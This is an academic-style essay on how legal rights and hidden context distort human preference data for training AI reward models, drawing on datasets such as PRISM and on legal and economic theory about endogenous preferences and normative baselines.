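Published preference datasets include many details about the people choosing but almost nothing about their legal rights. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries rated replies from 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), raters in India and the United States judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

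| What the dataset describes | PRISM | DICES | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the person was | Country of birth and country of residence | India or United States | One of five countries |
| Who the person was | Age, gender, religion, ethnicity, education, work and marital status, among others | Gender, ethnicity and age group | Age, gender and ethnicity |
| Why they chose as they did | Ratings of seven possible reasons, plus written feedback | Answers to 16 or 24 questions about safety | Written explanations for 44% of annotations |
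| Who held a right and whether it could be sold | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Legal limits, defaults and the cost of refusing | None listed | None listed | None listed |

These gaps matter mainly when the reply is about rights, such as when it advises a tenant on whether to leave. The seven reasons in PRISM include factual accuracy, safety and whether the reply reflected the person's values, but not whether its advice was lawful or usable where the person lived. An annotator for Community Alignment could mention this in a written explanation, but a developer would have to search the text for it.

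A clerk could add some legal fields to PRISM, since it records each conversation's date and each participant's country. But it doesn't record which state American participants lived in, and privacy law differs between states. Another 177 participants lived outside their country of birth. The laws where they grew up may also have shaped their answers, if a law's effect can outlast the law, as the minimum-wage experiment by Falk and colleagues suggests.

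PRISM records that each participant consented to the study and was at least 18. This consent covers data collection and doesn't show what rights the participant had in the situations she discussed. DICES includes a question about whether the rater knew the conversation's topic, but nothing closer to whether she knew the law.

Dataset documentation wouldn't fill the gap either. Datasheets and data statements, two common templates, describe a dataset as a whole, including how its makers collected it and who took part. Their legal questions, such as those about consent and permitted uses, mostly concern the dataset itself. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) turns some of this information into fields that software can read. Its description of DICES has a property for annotators' demographics, and a developer could add a similar one for annotators'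 legal position. But a dataset that mixed regimes A and B would still need to record that position separately for each choice.

### Giving the record to the model

The simplest way to use a legal record is to add it to the model's input. The developer puts a sentence such as "the user owned her data and could sell it" before each comparison and trains as usual. This works only if the sentence affects the model's output.

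Pitis and colleagues tested this with more than 20,000 examples written by GPT-4 Turbo, arranged in pairs so that the context alone determined the better answer. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay gives nutritional facts if it is for a nutrition class and discusses the restaurant trade if it is for a business competition. When people checked 100 examples from each of the dataset's two versions, they agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time.

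Without the context, every model was right about half the time, as the design guaranteed. With a one-sentence criterion, an existing reward model reached 86.7%, and a version the researchers trained further on such pairs reached 98.5%. The second figure overstates how well the method generalizes because the training and test examples came from the same process. On a dataset by other researchers, the two models scored 67.9% and 78.7% with context.

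The researchers also found that models can ignore context. They took comparisons with known answers and added an instruction to rate bad responses higher, which should have pushed agreement with the original answers well below 50%. One version of Meta's Llama 3 still agreed with 86.5% of them on one dataset, compared with 88.3% without context. The specially trained model's agreement fell to 29.3%. A developer can run a similar check on a legal record by changing only who holds the right and seeing whether privacy's lead changes by about 2.28, the gap between regimes A and B.

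The record can also be used to group the data, with part of the model reserved for each legal regime. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared three designs. Their basic model adds the context label to its input. Their multihead model turns the conversation into a list of features, then scores them with a separate component, or head, for each context. A third version adds a network that predicts the context from the features, and training penalises features that make this prediction accurate. When training included some mismatches between the standard and the type of conversation, the third version did best and the multihead model came second.

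Grouping needs plenty of data for each group. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a dataset on values in several countries, calls PRISM too small for training country-specific adaptors, which are added to a shared model to adjust it to one country. After removing prompts that users had not written themselves, *PLURAL* still had 53,988 rows from Community Alignment for India and 32,648 for Brazil. The Indian rows might support a good model of Indian users' choices. But if one national law covers all of them, positivity fails, and adding a legal field wouldn't help because it would have the same value in every Indian row.

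The answers people compare also have to differ in ways that the law makes relevant. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models everyday prompts and found that in 60–80% of cases a model's set of four replies contained none that favoured traditional values, or none that favoured economic and physical security, so people who wanted such replies could not show it. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies together that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60% on average.

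A legal record has the same limitation. If all four replies to a tenant assume that she can refuse to leave, her choice won't show how she would respond to advice for someone who can't, even if her lease is labelled accurately. A developer could adapt the method of Zhang and colleagues by asking for replies that assume different legal positions.

### When the model has to guess the context

Pitis and colleagues split a model's error into two parts. Let Δ(c) be the true lead of one answer over another in context c, Δ̂(c) the model's estimate of it, and ĉ the context the model assumes. Then

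error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term is the error the model would make even if given the correct context, and the second is the error from using the wrong one. If a model has learned the scores for regimes A and B perfectly, the first term is zero, but if it applies regime B's scores to a regime A user, the second is 2.28.

More detailed context reduces the first term but may be harder to supply. Pitis and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the context states which response is preferred. Predicting the preference is then trivial, but supplying the context requires solving the original problem. A legal field such as "would have sold if the law had allowed it" comes close to this extreme. It would make regime C easy to correct, but a coder could fill it in only if she already knew what the user wanted.

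If the log doesn't record the law that applied to each choice, the law becomes what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, meaning information that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. The paper proves that ordinary training then ranks options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each option by the average probability that people choose it over the others. With only two options, this amounts to a majority vote.

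Training a preference model on everyone's choices works like a vote, which counts how many people prefer each option but not how strongly. Suppose 20% of users live where an employer may dismiss them over an illness, and keeping their medical records private is worth 10 more to them than sharing them. For the other 80%, sharing is worth 1 more than privacy. Privacy is then better on average, since 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but a model trained on everyone's choices ranks sharing higher. If the log recorded the employment law, the model could learn a separate ranking for each group. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons when the context is hidden, even with unlimited data.

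A developer may still be able to detect that the recorded features omit relevant context. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the recorded features explain, which falls when hidden context matters more. They tested the method on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later used. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower value for the combined data indicated that raters had used different standards, even though no label showed which standard each rater had used.

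A low r² doesn't identify the hidden context, which could be a law, the raters' tastes or the wording of their instructions. The method also needs varied data. A developer who has only the pooled log of regimes A and B knows just that 31% of users chose privacy. Two narrow ranges of scores close together would fit that figure, and so would two wide ranges further apart, so she can't tell from the log that hidden context is present.

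The ranges can make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers whose value depends heavily on hidden context. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. The cautious version of one of their models did so for 13.4%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. A developer could apply the same caution where an unrecorded law might reverse the ranking. However, this would favour the answer whose score varies less, which may not be the one that protects the user's rights.

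Another option is to infer each person's context from her earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as five invented users would, then write a profile of each user from a sample of these labels. Their model predicted 52.8% of choices correctly with no profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices and 76.2% with one based on 32. With the user's actual profile, it predicted 80.3%. The invented users followed their profiles by design. Real people may be harder to profile, since personal information added very little to the predictions in Chen and Zheng's study.

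*PRISM-X* (2026) points out that few datasets have the features needed for personalised preference learning, and uses PRISM because it links each person's choices to a detailed profile. But even a good profile can confuse a user's rights with her tastes. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of users from regimes A and B and has lost track of which is which. The probability that a user who ended up with privacy came from regime A is

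0.52 / (0.52 + 0.10) = 84%

The 100 users who chose privacy in regime B would therefore look like regime A users. The model would attribute their choices to a right they never had, even though they were the ones who paid for privacy.

### Errors in the record

Even with a record, coders may disagree about what to enter. None of the datasets above measures agreement between legal coders, but annotators often disagree on related tasks. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of about 65% on which of two chatbot replies is better. In the smaller DICES set, experts and the majority of ordinary raters disagreed about whether 34% of the conversations were safe. Only the experts called the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the majority did in 4%. Deciding whether a conversation is safe takes more judgement than looking up a statute, so these figures are a better guide to disagreement over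 fields such as "coerced" than over who holds a right.

Random labelling errors make the law's effect look smaller. If coders mislabel 10% of the users in each regime, the group labelled A contains 90% regime A users and 10% regime B users. Privacy is then chosen by 47.8% of users in the group labelled A and 14.2% in the group labelled B. The gap shrinks from 42 percentage points to 33.6, and $2 scores slightly above privacy even in the group labelled A. If the developer knows the error rate e, she can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2e, here 0.8. She can estimate e by having a lawyer check a sample of the labels.

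This correction assumes that both regimes have equal numbers of users and that errors are equally common in each. The lopsided disagreement in DICES suggests that the second assumption may be unrealistic. If ordinary coders often overlook a right that lawyers would find, the errors will mostly put regime A users in the group labelled B. The developer should therefore keep every coder's answer, not only the majority answer, and record each coder's training.

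A coder who records the statute correctly can also misinterpret the choice, because people act on the law as they understand it. The regime B user in the table thought he owned his data. He kept his $2 because he saw no reason to buy something he already had, so his choice gives little evidence of how much he values privacy. If the record contained only the statute, the model would treat his choice as a preference for the money.

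The record should therefore include both the legal position and the user's belief about it. Asking about the belief before the choice may remind the user of her rights and change what she does, while asking afterwards may prompt an answer that justifies what she did. The developer could ask some randomly selected users before the choice and others after it, and compare their choices with those of users who were not asked.

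### Privacy and old logs

Detailed records can identify people even without their names. With ten yes-or-no fields, many people in a log of 1,000 users could have a unique combination of answers. PRISM links each person's religion, ethnicity, country and conversations through a single code. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to leave out names and addresses, and ran software that flagged 1,111 of about 106,500 texts for possible personal details. They checked the 167 flagged texts that people had written, and all were false alarms. But checking for names and addresses doesn't show whether a combination of ordinary facts could identify someone.

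Fields that a clerk takes from a statute add little to this risk. Anyone who knows a user's legal position and the date can look up who held the right, so the entry reveals nothing further about her. A developer could publish the legal fields and withhold the country, which would make the user harder to identify. The personal fields are riskier because a record of what she would have lost by refusing may reveal her income, her employer or a court case. The developer may have to publish such facts in broad categories or leave them out.

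Users' beliefs about their rights are the hardest fields to add to an old log, because nobody can reliably reconstruct what a user believed three years ago. The law of 2023 can still be looked up, and a firm that keeps old versions of its product can check which box it had ticked in advance. The developer should record a missing belief as unknown, because filling it in with the most common answer would make a guess about the user look like evidence about the law.

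An annotator who can see what the user chose may also let that choice influence the context they record. Pitis and colleagues inadvertently measured how large this effect could be. They had GPT-4 write a context for each of 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between chatbot replies. Their model agreed with 77.2% of people's choices without a context and with 78.1% when GPT-4 wrote one from the prompt and the two replies. When GPT-4 also saw which reply the person had chosen, agreement rose to 90.9%. Much of that gain probably arose because the contexts contained information about the person's choice.

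A legal coder could make the same mistake with the privacy logs. If she sees that a user kept his privacy, she may be more likely to record that refusing was easy. The model would then learn that easy refusals lead to privacy, partly because of how she filled in the field. The developer can prevent this by hiding the outcome until she has finished coding.

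## The case that no preference exists apart from legal rights

The corrections described so far assume that people have an underlying desire, which the law then distorts. In the equations for regimes A and B, that desire was d, how much more people prefer privacy to $2 when nobody holds the right to the data. The difficulty was to find the value of d, but some legal scholars and economists doubt that it always has one. They argue that every bargain depends on how the state allocates rights, and that this allocation changes what people want.

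### The law behind every bargain

*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) reviews a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another and otherwise to leave most economic matters alone. Hale replied that a government already compels people when it protects property, because it makes everyone except the owner keep away from his property, even those who would have handled it peacefully. The owner can release anyone from this duty, so he can charge for doing so.

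On this view, someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is buying legal permission to eat them. Hale's more serious example is a worker who owns nothing. No law forbids him to eat in general, but property law forbids him to eat any particular food without its owner's permission. It also stops him from growing food on other people's land or making goods with their machines. He needs money to buy permission, and he can usually earn that money only by working on an employer's terms. Hale concludes that the law coerces him into wage work.

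Workers have some power of their own because they can withhold their labour, and Hale says the law neither creates nor destroys this power. But they exchange their labour for money, and the law protects the employer's right to withhold that money. Even a wage bargain therefore depends partly on how the state has allocated rights.

Hale did not think this made bargains wrong. He wanted to define "coercion" without moral judgement because he thought the usual meaning was circular. Most people would call it a threat if a driver demanded $1,000 to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but an offer if a man demanded $1,000 to take a job. Hale traced the difference to the driver's existing duty to take care, so anyone who calls only the driver coercive has already decided who owes what to whom. The same circularity makes it hard to fill in a "coerced" field consistently in a legal record. According to *Are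 Markets Coercive?*, progressive legal scholars and conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari now use Hale's argument to indict capitalism.

Hale points out that many workers take factory jobs to avoid something worse, so a model trained on employment records could wrongly infer that people enjoy the work. But his argument assumes that people have desires, and he even infers them from what people buy. He reasons that if someone pays five cents for peanuts, going without them or buying from another owner must be at least as bad for him as losing the five cents. This is the constraint approach, which treats a choice as evidence of how someone ranks the options the law has left open. A sceptic who denies that such a ranking exists apart from law needs the further premise that the law changes the ranking itself.

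### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, supplies that premise. By "endogenous" he means that preferences are partly a product of the law that is supposed to satisfy them. His argument has four premises:

1. Every legal system has to allocate each disputed right to someone.
2. Giving a right to one person often makes her value it more, and makes the person who lacks it value it less.
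3. Explanations that leave preferences unchanged do not fully account for this difference.
4. Nobody can observe what people would want if the law had allocated nothing.

He concludes that for some goods there is no preference independent of law. A government can't be neutral between people's preferences if it doesn't know what they are until it has acted.

Sunstein argues that a railway has a legal right to pollute even if the state makes no rule about its smoke, because the state would stop the neighbours from using force against it. Calabresi and Melamed made the same point about car accidents. This is a reply to a possible objection to the first premise, that the state can stay out of a dispute by making no rule.

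His answer also casts doubt on the survey question that asked users to imagine that nobody owned their data. If nobody has a right to stop the firm from using the data, the firm is free to use it, which is close to regime B. A survey that instead offers each user a free choice between privacy and $2 gives her the right to take either one, which is a third allocation of rights. The d of −1.06 calculated from such a survey would describe what people want under that allocation. It would be no closer to a preference without law than the 0.08 from regime A or the −2.20 from regime B.

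To support the second premise, Sunstein relies on surveys and experiments on the endowment effect. He suggests that a right can seem to belong naturally to whoever the law gives it to, and that people may learn to appreciate a right by using it. He also thinks that changing the law on sexual harassment changed attitudes towards harassment.

The third premise is the weakest. Sunstein lists several explanations that involve no change in preferences, such as that an owner may hold out for a better price or may fear regretting a trade that turns out badly. He replies only that such explanations "do not appear sufficient". If they were sufficient, holding a right would change how people bargain without changing their preferences, and a developer could still hope to recover those preferences.

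Laws can also change what people want by limiting what they can have. Sunstein recalls the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and suggests that people who have never had clean air may care less about it. Users in regime C, where the law forbids them to sell their data, might similarly come to dislike the idea of selling it. Listing their options correctly would not remove this effect, and their first choices after a repeal might still reflect the ban. Sunstein admits that such adaptation is hard to distinguish from a lack of information, or from sensible choices by people with little money.

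A developer might try to avoid the problem by asking people which law they would vote for, but existing law may shape their votes too. Sunstein gives the example of an American programme that barred states whose air met national standards in 1977 from letting it get dirtier, even if it would have stayed very clean. He attributes the programme partly to politicians from states with dirtier air, who wanted to stop polluting companies from moving away. He suspects it also appealed to the public because people saw any decline in their existing air quality as a loss.

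### The Coase theorem and cost-benefit analysis

According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing, a right will end up in the same hands whoever the law gives it to first. If this were true of real data, a developer could ignore who had the right first, because the final owner would be whoever valued it most. The theorem assumes that people value a thing equally whether or not they own it, which Hoffman and Spitzer call basic independence.

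Spitzer saw how firmly lawyers held this assumption when he was a student in 1975. His professor, Robert Ellickson, asked a class the lowest price at which they would sell their annotated first-year casebooks, then the most they would pay to get them back from a lost-and-found that had become the legal owner. Most students asked for far more than they would pay. Ellickson told them the answers were supposed to be the same and that some of them must not be telling the truth.

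If basic independence held in the privacy example, the same share of users would have privacy under regimes A and B, instead of 52% and 10%. Sunstein accepts the theorem's other claim, that the outcome is efficient whoever starts with the right. In the smelter example, the homeowner would neither sell clean air nor buy it, so no trade would benefit both sides under either law. Clean air and smoke are therefore both efficient, and a developer can't use efficiency to decide which people want.

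Duncan Kennedy, a leading figure in critical legal studies, a movement that looks for the political choices within legal reasoning, used the gap between buying and selling prices to attack cost-benefit analysis. His target was the Kaldor–Hicks test, which approves a change in the law if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Take a user who would pay $5 a month for privacy but ask $80 to give it up, the median answers in Winegar and Sunstein's survey, and a firm that would gain $20 a month from her data:

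| Who holds the right now | Proposed change | Gain to the winner | Loss to the loser | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Give it to the firm | $20 | $80 | Reject |
| The firm | Give it to the user | $5 | $20 | Reject |

Whichever law is already in force passes the test, so an analyst can get either answer by choosing whose right to start from. In *Law and Economics from the Perspective of CLS*, a later summary of this critique, Kennedy calls the test unworkable and incoherent on its own terms. He adds that liberals and conservatives can manipulate it as easily as the open-ended policy analysis it was supposed to replace.

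A preference model can build in the same choice of starting point without anyone intending it. Suppose a government asks an AI system whether to transfer the right over personal data from users to firms. A system that relies on regime A's scores will value the lost privacy at the price users would demand to give it up, while one that relies on regime B's scores will value it at the price they would pay to get it, so the two systems could recommend opposite laws for identical populations.

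Hoffman and Spitzer criticise Kennedy and another legal scholar, Mark Kelman, for not addressing the economic evidence on when and why the two prices differ, though they acknowledge that much of it appeared later. This evidence matters because Kennedy's objection applies only when the other side's valuation falls between the two prices. Under either starting point, the test gives the right to the firm if it would gain $100 a month and to the user if the firm would gain $3.

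### Whether a rational chooser lies underneath

A developer could respond that the law's influence is a kind of mistake, and try to work out what each person would choose without it. Economists use a similar method, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification, for other inconsistent choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this method assumes a perfectly rational chooser inside each person, trapped in a shell of human psychology. Their examples are display shelves and coffee mugs rather than legal rights, but their argument applies wherever an irrelevant circumstance changes what people choose.

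Their main target is the work of the economist Richard Thaler and Sunstein, who is himself a sceptic about preferences. In a 2003 paper, Sunstein and Thaler wrote that if the layout of a cafeteria affects what customers choose, their true preferences "do not formally exist". Yet in *Nudge*, their 2008 book, they recommend policies that make people better off by their own judgement. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

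Infante and colleagues test this standard with an imaginary customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much healthier the fruit is, but he may find that no principle of reasoning determines how to weigh pleasure against health. If so, his choices can depend on the layout, as Joe's do, without violating any such principle.

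A critic could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options. Infante and colleagues reply that SuperReasoner would then have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit, possibly an arbitrary one, and that this ranking would not reveal a preference Joe already had.

The 420 users in the privacy example who would neither sell their privacy for $2 nor buy it for $2 may be in the same position. Some may be making a mistake that a developer could correct, for instance because they don't know what their data reveal. But others could know all the facts and still find no answer to how much money a given loss of privacy is worth. Telling these users more about their data or giving them longer to decide would not produce the single ranking that the developer wants.

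Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive one has presumably made an error, because everyone can agree that paying less is better. They see no such objective ranking in a choice about a coffee mug. In one experiment they describe, students who already owned a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap seems irrational, but an economist can't infer from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

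Hausman disputed their account, and in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* later defended purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which broadly concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which broadly concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist can then look for a coherent version of someone's preferences without supposing that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside her. This avoids the psychological objection, but a developer could not score the 420 users from coherence alone. Their preferences would become coherent if they all agreed to buy privacy for $2, in which case 52% of users would prefer privacy, or if they all agreed to sell it, in which case 10% would.

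### Three claims of different strength

These writers support different claims, which have different consequences for a preference model.

| Claim | Who supports it | Consequence for a preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Desire is hard to know | Hale, whose argument goes no further; Hoffman and Spitzer, who say the source of the price gap is still unsettled | The developer should keep correcting for options and payments, and report how uncertain the result is |
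| Choices cannot reveal it | Kennedy, whose objection needs no stronger claim; Sunstein, in his more cautious passages | Larger logs will not help, so the developer needs other evidence or an assumption about which allocation to start from |
| There is nothing to know | Sunstein, for some goods; Infante and colleagues, for some pairs of options | A "corrected" score is a preference that the developer has constructed |

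Sunstein moves between the last two claims. He writes that there is no way to identify the preferences people would have without law, which suggests they would have some. But he also writes that "sometimes there is no such thing as a prelegal or prepolitical 'preference'". The choices in regimes A and B are consistent with both statements. The developer has too few equations to find d if it exists, and if it doesn't, the symbol refers to nothing and any value she assigns to it fits the data equally well.

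Whether d exists matters when she looks for evidence beyond choices. If it does, one survey can measure it better than another, so she has a reason to improve the wording. If it doesn't, each new wording creates a new situation in which people form a preference, and no answer is closer to the truth than another.

### How far the argument reaches

Many choices barely change when rights change. In the privacy example, 58% of users would end up with the same thing under regimes A and B. Sunstein cites experiments that found a gap between buyers and sellers for mugs and pens but none for tokens that stood for money. He also grants that some preferences come from social norms independent of law, and that a government can often be neutral on a narrow question because the rule at issue doesn't affect what people want. None of the writers discussed here claims that every preference depends on the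 law.

But Sunstein's concession covers only one rule at a time, and Hale's argument helps explain why. A user who would choose $2 over privacy under both regimes is comparing her data with what $2 can buy, which depends on what the owners of food and housing can charge her. Her choice may stay the same when the law reassigns the right to her data, but change if the state gives her free housing. A developer who compares regimes A and B can therefore show only that the user's choice does not depend on data law.

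Dependence on the law is also a matter of degree. The preference of the user who would pay $5 for privacy and accept $80 to give it up is unsettled only between those prices. If the alternative to privacy is $100, she will end up with the money whoever holds the right, and if it is $3, she will end up with privacy. For someone who would pay $9 and accept $10, the preference is almost completely settled. Sunstein likewise says that policymakers can often work with a fairly narrow range of prices, though he thinks the gap is a serious problem for natural resources. A developer could therefore use the offers people respond to in the same way under both laws and leave the rest unranked. But Bradley–Terry scores always rank one option above another or make them equal, so the developer would need a model that can also leave two options unranked.

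Even if no preference exists apart from legal rights, there is still something to know, because how a person is disposed to choose under a given law is a fact about her. Nobody has an accent independent of her upbringing, but linguists can still record how she speaks. Similarly, a user may refuse to sell her privacy for $2 if she owns it, and refuse to pay $2 for it if the firm owns it. She can have both dispositions at once, and a model given the legal regime as a label can learn both.

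The sceptics can accept this. Infante and colleagues say that Joe's choices are consistent as he sees them, because to him "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" are different options. A developer who only wants to predict what people will do under a known law needs only these dispositions. If she wants one score for privacy under every law, she has to combine the dispositions or choose between them, and a formal proof shows that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they depart from it. She also can't use the scores to defend the law that produced them because, as Sunstein argues, preferences created by a legal rule can't justify that rule. If users in regime A refuse to sell their data because the law made it theirs, their refusals are not evidence that the law was right to do so.

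## The case for choosing a baseline openly

A developer who accepts the sceptics' arguments still has to give her model some score for privacy. To call regime A's 52% for privacy or regime B's 10% distorted, she needs a normative baseline, meaning an allocation of rights she treats as the neutral starting point. Some economists and philosophers accept that choosing a baseline takes a value judgement. They want whoever makes that judgement to state it, give reasons for it and let others dispute it.

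### Declaring which choices count

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define a person's welfare by her choices and not by any aim behind them, so they don't have to assume that she has a true preference. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may change what she picks but that the analyst does not count when judging how well off she is. The order of the options is one example, and a default is another. The analyst then declares a welfare-relevant domain, the set of situations whose choices she will take as guidance. Within that domain,

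x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

and P* means that x is better for her than y. If she sometimes takes x and sometimes y, the two may stay unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never runs in a circle, and that any other rule that never overrules a choice leaves more pairs unranked.

The developer could treat the holder of the right as an ancillary condition and exclude neither regime. If monotonicity holds, privacy is then better for 10% of users and $2 is better for 48%, while the 42% who switch stay unranked. Adding a third regime could enlarge this unranked group but never shrink it, because one contrary choice is enough to cancel a ranking. The developer can rank every user only by excluding a regime, and the result depends on which one. Excluding regime B gives 52% for privacy, while excluding regime A gives 10%.

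Bernheim and Rangel also show that changing only an ancillary condition always has an ambiguous effect on welfare. If who holds the right is such a condition, their method can't show that users are better off under regime A than under regime B.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest identifying ancillary conditions, which belong to the choosing rather than to the option, by asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is equally red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option, whereas the moment at which a person decides belongs to the choosing. Secrecy is like colour, since data are equally secret whoever decided to keep them so. A user's reluctance to part with something that is hers is harder to classify. If she feels it only while deciding, it looks like an ancillary condition, but if she resents the loss for years, it is part of the outcome. Bernheim and Rangel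 accept that analysts will draw the line differently, and claim only that their method shows where those analysts disagree.

They are more definite about misunderstandings. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look only to the left before crossing. This doesn't mean they wanted to be hit, and an analyst should rely on the occasions when they noticed the traffic. A regime B user who thought he already owned his data made a similar mistake. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 regime B users thought this and therefore didn't buy privacy. Of the other 700, 100 chose privacy, or 14%. If the mistaken users had the same tastes as the rest, the gap between the regimes would still be about 38 percentage points. Mistakes of this kind could explain the whole gap only if about 808 users had made them.

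Another possible rule is to follow what a person usually chooses and ignore the exceptions. Bernheim and Rangel object that the result depends on how one counts situations, and that people may decide best in a rare situation. If a developer followed the most common legal regime in her log, the firm's market share would determine her baseline.

They would like such exclusions to be stated explicitly and, where possible, justified by objective criteria. Anyone who disagrees can then put the excluded choices back and see whether the conclusion changes.

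### Treating the law's pull as an error or a preference

Economists call it normative ambiguity when they can't tell whether a pattern of behaviour reflects people's interests or a mistake. Goldin and Reck, whose earlier method separated consistent choosers from switchers, represent the ambiguity with a single number. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2020), they assume that people act as if leaving a default cost them an amount γ. A person who leaves it then has

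welfare = value of the option she picks − π × γ

where π is the share of the apparent cost that really makes her worse off. If γ is the effort of filling in forms, π is 1. If she never thought of changing, π is 0. If she overestimates the effort, π lies in between. Choices can reveal the value of the options and the size of γ, but Goldin and Reck find it hard to imagine a convincing test for π.

In the privacy case, the law serves as the default. Suppose a regime A user values privacy at $1.50 but acts as if giving up her right cost a further $1. She turns down an offer of $2. Selling would have made her 50 cents better off if π is 0 and 50 cents worse off if π is 1, but she would have refused in both cases. An assistant that advises her on the offer therefore needs a value for π, which it can't infer from her refusal.

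The judgement can reverse a policy recommendation. Using data from one company's pension plan, Goldin and Reck calculated that the company should make employees choose for themselves if less than 8% of γ (about $160 for the median employee) was real. Above that threshold, it should set the default that the fewest people would leave. When π is high enough, forcing everyone to choose is the worst policy. An earlier study by Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov had found that the best default hardly depended on why people followed defaults. Goldin and Reck explain that this tends to hold only when the planner can't make people choose for themselves.

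Reck and Seibold apply the same idea in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (2023) to people who judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is the usual explanation of the endowment effect. They count the feeling of gain or loss as part of a person's welfare if the analyst judges it a genuine preference (π = 1) and leave it out if she judges it an error (π = 0).

They apply their approach to retirement in Germany, where more workers stop exactly at the official "normal" age than financial incentives can explain. In their simplest model, raising that age by a year improves welfare whether the pull of the official age is an error or a preference. If it is an error, workers had been retiring too early and the change corrects this. If it is a preference, workers now compare their years of leisure with a lower standard and feel less loss. Large payments for retiring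 later, however, are justified if the pull is an error, but overly large ones reduce welfare if it is a preference. People who disagree about π can therefore agree on some policies but not on others.

For the privacy data, π = 1 means accepting that 52% of users prefer privacy under regime A's law and 10% under regime B's. Choosing π = 0 does not produce a single figure, because the developer must also decide which loss people were avoiding. Reck and Seibold note that people may dislike losing the object or losing the money. Until the developer decides which loss applies, the share who prefer privacy could be anywhere from 10% to 52%.

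A stated judgement can also have implications that its author would reject. In the simplest model, a lower reference point is always better, so a government could spare people losses by persuading them that their data had never belonged to them. Reck and Seibold see a similar problem with pensions, where the model implies setting the official retirement age as high as possible. They show that this conclusion can change if people also feel losses in consumption.

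### The candidate baselines

The simplest baseline is the law in force. A legislature has already chosen it, and users have made their plans around it. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) argues for a "law-first" approach to alignment in general, which would give a developer a reason to start there. But this baseline is circular if the developer uses the scores to judge the law, as Sunstein's argument implies. It would also reward lobbying. A firm that persuaded a government to give it the right to users' data would lower the value the model assigns to their privacy without changing any user's mind.

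A developer might instead use the legal regime that best protects the weaker party. The assistant's mistakes then tend to be the less harmful kind. Wrongly keeping data private costs the user $2, while wrongly releasing a medical record does harm that nobody can undo. But it is hard to decide which regime protects users best. Regime A leaves users free to sell their data, even when a landlord or employer pressures them to. Regime C forbids sales, which removes both the pressure and the freedom.

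Weighting each regime equally is appealing because it favours no country's law. Someone who didn't know which regime she would live under might accept it. However, the result depends on what counts as a separate regime. Regimes A and B average 31%, but if a second country adopts regime B's rules, its users choose the same way, and it is counted separately, the average falls to 24%.

The preferences people have when neither side holds the right seem closest to what people mean by a desire independent of law. But only a survey can create that situation, and Sunstein's argument implies that the survey would allocate rights too.

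Finally, the developer could let users decide by having the assistant ask each of them whether to treat them as owning their data or as having to buy privacy. The answer would affect only the 42% who switch. If 60% of them chose to be treated as owners, the share preferring privacy would be 10% + 0.6 × 42%, or about 35%. Bernheim and Rangel warn against treating such a choice between choices as decisive, because it is itself a choice made in a particular situation, and ranking it above the others takes a further judgement. The developer can avoid this objection by defending the question as a way to give users authority over their own assistant, rather than as a better measure of what they want.

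| Baseline | Share preferring privacy to $2 | Lead of privacy | Can the choice logs supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | 52% in A, 10% in B, none in C | +0.08 in A, −2.20 in B | Yes for A and B, **no** for C |
| Most protective of the weaker party | 52% if that is A, none if it is C | +0.08 if A | Yes for A, **no** for C |
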